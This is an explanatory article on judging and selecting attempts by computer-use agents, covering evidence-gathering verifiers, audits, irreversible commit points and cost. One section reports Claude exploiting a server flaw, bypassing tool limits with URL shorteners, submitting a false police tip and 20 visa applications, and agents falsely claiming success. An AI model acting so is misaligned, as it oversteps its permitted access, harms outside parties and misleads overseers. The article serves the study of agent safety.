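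Disagreement among judges is more useful for deciding which attempts to leave out of training data. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a judge with 9 billion parameters on attempts about which strong judges had nearly all agreed, then gave it extra training on failures that looked like successes. On the hard cases, it caught 57.6% of the failures, up from 14.1% before training. But it also accepted fewer of the successful attempts, 66.3% instead of 97.7%.

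### Judges that look for evidence

Behavior Judge compares attempts with each other, which worked better on OSWorld than rating them separately. But the comparison always picks a winner. If all five attempts saved the spreadsheet in the wrong folder, the judge would still choose the one that looked best, so the harness still needs a way to reject every attempt.

The record of an attempt may not contain the evidence a judge needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the decisive fact may be in a file, a database or the current state of the screen. In that case, the judge can read the file or query the database before it decides. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gather evidence this way with judges that only read the record. Those that gathered evidence did consistently better, but they still made many mistakes.

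Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a judge that can inspect the computer after the agent stops:

1. It looks at the application and its files to learn where evidence might be.
2. It turns the user's request into a list of requirements.
3. It checks each one by reading the screen, files or databases, using only commands that the harness permits for reading.
4. It accepts the attempt if evidence supports every essential requirement, and rejects it if at least two separate checks show that one has failed. Otherwise it abstains.

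The judge can use the agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement was met. For the spreadsheet task, the judge would open the saved file and look for "Quantity". The benchmark's checker does much the same, but somebody had to write that program for the task in advance.

On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, while an ordinary judge on the same model accepted 27.9%. VeriCUA reached a decision on 78% of the attempts, and 88.7% of those decisions matched the official checker. The checker may be wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed. Across three benchmarks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of success. The agents ran on the same model as the judge, so better evidence can help a judge even when it shares the agent's weaknesses.

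A judge can also use evidence specific to the web. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes one that reads the requests a browser sends to a website, which can show whether a search filter took effect. It agreed with people 97.0% of the time on attempts by three agents, compared with 84.7 to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. The judges ran on different models, so the requests may not account for the whole difference.

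A model can also write a checking program for each task. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), such programs accepted 3.5% of failed results, while a model judging the results directly accepted 31.7%. The programs also accepted fewer of the successful results, 77.8% compared with 98.6%. If 20% of attempts succeeded, 85% of the results accepted by the programs would be successful, compared with 44% of those accepted by the model.

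A strict judge does less harm when the agent makes several attempts. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of good attempts, the judge will accept at least one good attempt out of five 93% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the chance is 53%. In reinforcement learning, wrong rejections do more harm, because they make the agent less likely to repeat work it did correctly.

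Judges can differ greatly in strictness even when they all agree with people fairly well. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested four judges on 100 attempts, of which people had labelled 56 as failures. One judge accepted two of the failures, while another accepted ten. The developers chose the stricter judge because its acceptances were more trustworthy.

### Checking the judge

A developer can't rely on a judge's published error rates when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that those rates can depend on which attempts are judged, and recommends having people audit a random sample. The sample must be random because checking only the judge's low-confidence verdicts would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. If people check 100 randomly chosen acceptances and find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all acceptances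 are wrong.

An audit can also correct an agent's estimated success rate. If people find that a judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, and it accepts 48% of a new agent's attempts at similar tasks, the estimated success rate is

(0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends this kind of correction for agents that handle transactions with customers. A company can learn from the corrected figure how often its agent succeeds, but not which customers received a wrong result.

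Human auditors miss failures too. In the test of the Universal Verifier, outside annotators first judged each attempt without help and then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier identified failures that the annotators had missed, although some annotators may have deferred to it. Collecting the human verdict first, as this test did, keeps an independent record for testing the judge.

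## Actions that cannot be undone, and the price of extra attempts

During an attempt, an agent may send an e-mail or buy something, and even perfect selection among finished attempts cannot undo that. Selection therefore works only if every attempt starts from the same state and the rejected ones have no lasting effects.

Behavior Judge met both conditions on OSWorld because each attempt ran on its own virtual machine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always carry over to real use. On a user's live desktop, simultaneous attempts can interfere with each other. Attempts on separate virtual machines can still interfere if they share an e-mail account, cloud storage or a shopping cart.

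Bhandari and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty. An agent that works on somebody's own computer has only that computer, so it isn't clear where the copies would come from. They consider it impractical to make the attempts one after another, too. Without a reset, the second attempt would start from whatever the first had left behind. (Choosing each action before the agent carries it out avoids the problem, since it needs only one machine.)

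### Which actions can be undone

Many actions in graphical interfaces are irreversible, as Lee and colleagues note, so correcting them afterwards is often unsafe. How much an agent can undo depends mostly on who else has received the result:

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in a copied virtual machine | Delete the copy | Nothing, if the machine had no outside connection |
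| Changing a shared document | Restore an earlier version | Colleagues may have used the wrong one |
| Sending a message | Ask the recipient to ignore it | The recipient has read it |
| Buying something | Cancel or return it | Fees, delays and money tied up |
| Submitting a form to a public authority | Ask the authority to withdraw it | An official record and wasted staff time |

The agent can't always tell from the screen which kind of action it is taking. Saving a file looks the same whether the folder is private or shared with the whole department.

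### Five attempts to book one flight

Suppose a user asks for a $300 flight and the harness starts five attempts. Each runs in its own virtual machine, but all five use the same airline account and credit card. Three book the right flight, one books the wrong date, and one gets stuck on the payment page. The judge correctly picks one of the three good attempts, but the user still has four tickets and a bill for $1,200.

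The attempts may not start from the same state. If the agent buys the last $300 seat in one attempt, it will find a higher price in the next, and the judge may mark that attempt down for booking an expensive flight.

Adding attempts makes this worse. If each attempt has a probability *q* of doing something harmful outside its virtual machine, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts does so is

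1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9% with five attempts and 9.6% with ten. Rejecting a harmful attempt afterwards doesn't undo the harm, so making several attempts and selecting the best can raise both the success rate and the risk of harm.

### Holding back the final action

A snapshot is a saved copy of a computer's state, from which the harness can start several identical machines. This protects the user's files and settings, but each machine also has the user's logins, so every attempt can still act on the same real accounts. Cutting off the network would prevent that, but then the agent couldn't look up flights.

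The harness can instead let every attempt prepare the work but only the chosen one finish it. Five agents would each fill in the booking and stop before paying. The judge would pick one, and only that agent would pay. Payment is the commit point here, the action that makes the work take effect in the outside world.

The agent still gets only one attempt at the commit itself. If selection raises the chance of a correctly prepared booking to 81%, as in the earlier example, and payment then works 97% of the time, the user gets the right ticket 79% of the time. Behavior Judge took an average of about 11 minutes per task to describe and compare attempts, which is long enough for a website to log the agent out. The fare may also change during that time, so the harness would need to check it again before paying.

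Some tasks have more than one commit point. An agent that finds a discrepancy in an expense claim may have to write to a colleague and wait for the answer. Five agents shouldn't all write to the same colleague, but none can continue without a reply. The harness could choose one attempt, let it send the message, then copy that attempt once the reply arrives. Each commit point adds another round of judging.

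Delayed sending keeps outgoing messages in a queue for a few minutes so a judge or the user can cancel them. It suits e-mail, but a shop or government website usually acts on a form as soon as it arrives. The delay is also useless if nobody notices the mistake in time.

The user can also approve the commit, which takes one approval request instead of hundreds, though people often approve mistakes. All of these safeguards except the snapshot depend on recognising the commit point. A button labelled "Continue" may submit a form, and some websites save what the agent types before it presses any button.

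### A false tip and 20 visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude took several kinds of unwanted action during tests and internal work. It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

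Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

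Claude also submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Reviews of the transcripts revealed the submissions before the department had processed any of them.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But the damage was limited partly because the tip ended up in spam and the applications were still pending, and an agent's developer can't count on either.

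Finding such cases afterwards is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious incidents, in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed some runs that had internet access, and so missed one of the four incidents. A broader search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

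These numbers don't measure how often agents submit unwanted forms, because that search was for something worse and covered many kinds of run. But they suggest that harmful actions can be far too rare for a benchmark to detect. If an agent took a harmful action in one of every 10,000 attempts, a single run of OSWorld's 361 tasks would have only a 3.5% chance of including one. If a company gave the agent 10,000 tasks a day, there would be about one harmful action a day, or ten if the harness made ten attempts at each task with access to real websites.

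A judge might not reject such an action anyway. Haiku was assigned tasks on web pages, so a judge that checked only whether it had completed the form could have accepted the attempt.

In most of the reported behaviour, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune describes another case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop before an irreversible step is therefore weaker protection than a block in the harness. Even a block needs testing, since Claude used URL shorteners to get around a tool's limits.

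*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites during testing, but an agent that books flights for a customer needs the live web.

### What one more success costs

Even when every attempt is safely isolated, somebody has to pay for it. With the August 2025 version of GPT-5, an OSWorld attempt by Agent S3 cost an average of $0.72, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report. Writing the description cost $0.11, and comparing ten attempts cost $0.03. If the $0.11 covers one attempt, the total for ten is

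10 × ($0.72 + $0.11) + $0.03 = $8.33.

The paper doesn't state whether the $0.11 covers one attempt or all ten. It says describing and judging are about five times cheaper than making the attempts, which fits a charge per attempt much better. The running times, however, suggest that the $0.11 covers all ten. At the published average of 433 seconds, 100 parallel workers would need more than four hours to describe all 3,610 attempts one by one, but they finished in 1 hour and 19 minutes. If the $0.11 covers all ten, the total is $7.34.

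The next table uses the higher reading and includes the full $0.03 cost of judging in every case. The last column divides the extra cost by the extra successes, both compared with a single attempt.

| Attempts per task | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.72 | 62.6% | – |
| 2 | $1.69 | 64.7% | $46 |
| 3 | $2.52 | 66.1% | $51 |
| 4 | $3.35 | 68.0% | $48 |
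| 5 | $4.18 | 66.9% | $81 |
| 10 | $8.33 | 69.9% | $104 |

A success with one attempt costs $1.15, and each additional success from ten attempts costs about 90 times as much. On the lower reading, each additional success would still cost $91. The rows for two to five attempts are uncertain, partly because a fifth attempt can hardly make the agent worse. Another test of four attempts also gave 66.5%, which would raise the $48 figure to $67.

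Much of the money is spent on tasks where selection can't help, because all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail. If the harness made extra attempts only at the 159 mixed tasks, each additional success would cost about $46 instead of $104. There is no way to tell in advance which tasks are mixed, but someone who files the same kind of claim every month could find out from earlier runs.

### A stronger model or a person instead

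These are 2025 prices, and prices change often, but if the costs of attempts, descriptions and judging all change in proportion, ten attempts will still cost about 11.6 times as much as one. A stronger model run once is the better choice if it succeeds at least as often as the attempt chosen from the ten and costs less than 11.6 times as much per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a 72.1% success rate in a single attempt, would have succeeded more often and cost less than ten GPT-5 attempts if its price were below $8.33 per task.

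Using a cheaper model for the attempts doesn't necessarily save money. Even with GPT-5 as the judge, ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini did worse than one by GPT-5. If GPT-5 also wrote the descriptions at the published cost, describing and judging alone would cost $1.13, more than the $0.72 for a single GPT-5 attempt. Selection makes more sense for somebody who already uses the best available model.

Alternatively, a person could check a single attempt. Suppose checking each result takes four minutes, roughly what people needed in the earlier test of Magentic-UI's display. Suppose also that the person catches three-quarters of the failures, fixes each of those in another four minutes and costs $40 an hour. GPT-5 fails about 37 out of 100 tasks, so the person would spend about eight and a half hours checking all 100 results and repairing 28 failures. Each additional success would cost about $12, if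 the person raised no false alarms. Ten attempts would be cheaper only if the person's time cost more than about $340 an hour, and two attempts only if it cost more than about $150 an hour.

Each repair costs more as the agent improves, because the person checking spends more time confirming correct work. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, each repair would cost about $74, and two attempts per task could be cheaper, at about $41 per additional success. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge achieves half of the possible gain, which is about the best that real judges achieved in most of the earlier tests.

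None of this is worth paying for on most OSWorld tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes, which costs $1.33 at the same wage, so doing it by hand is cheaper than checking the agent's work.

An agent that succeeds at a longer task saves more of a person's time, but each attempt also costs more. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 1.6 hours, worth $64. If each model call cost the same as in Agent S3's runs, which averaged 35 calls, an attempt with 318 calls would cost roughly $6.50. Ten attempts, with descriptions and judging, would cost about $75, more than paying the person to do the task.

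Selection could still be worthwhile if a failure costs much more than the time needed to redo the task, such as when a late claim means losing the reimbursement. Lower prices would also help, but even at a tenth of these prices, ten attempts would cost about $7.50 and would have to raise the success rate by about 11 percentage points to pay for themselves, compared with the 7.3 points gained from ten GPT-5 attempts on OSWorld.
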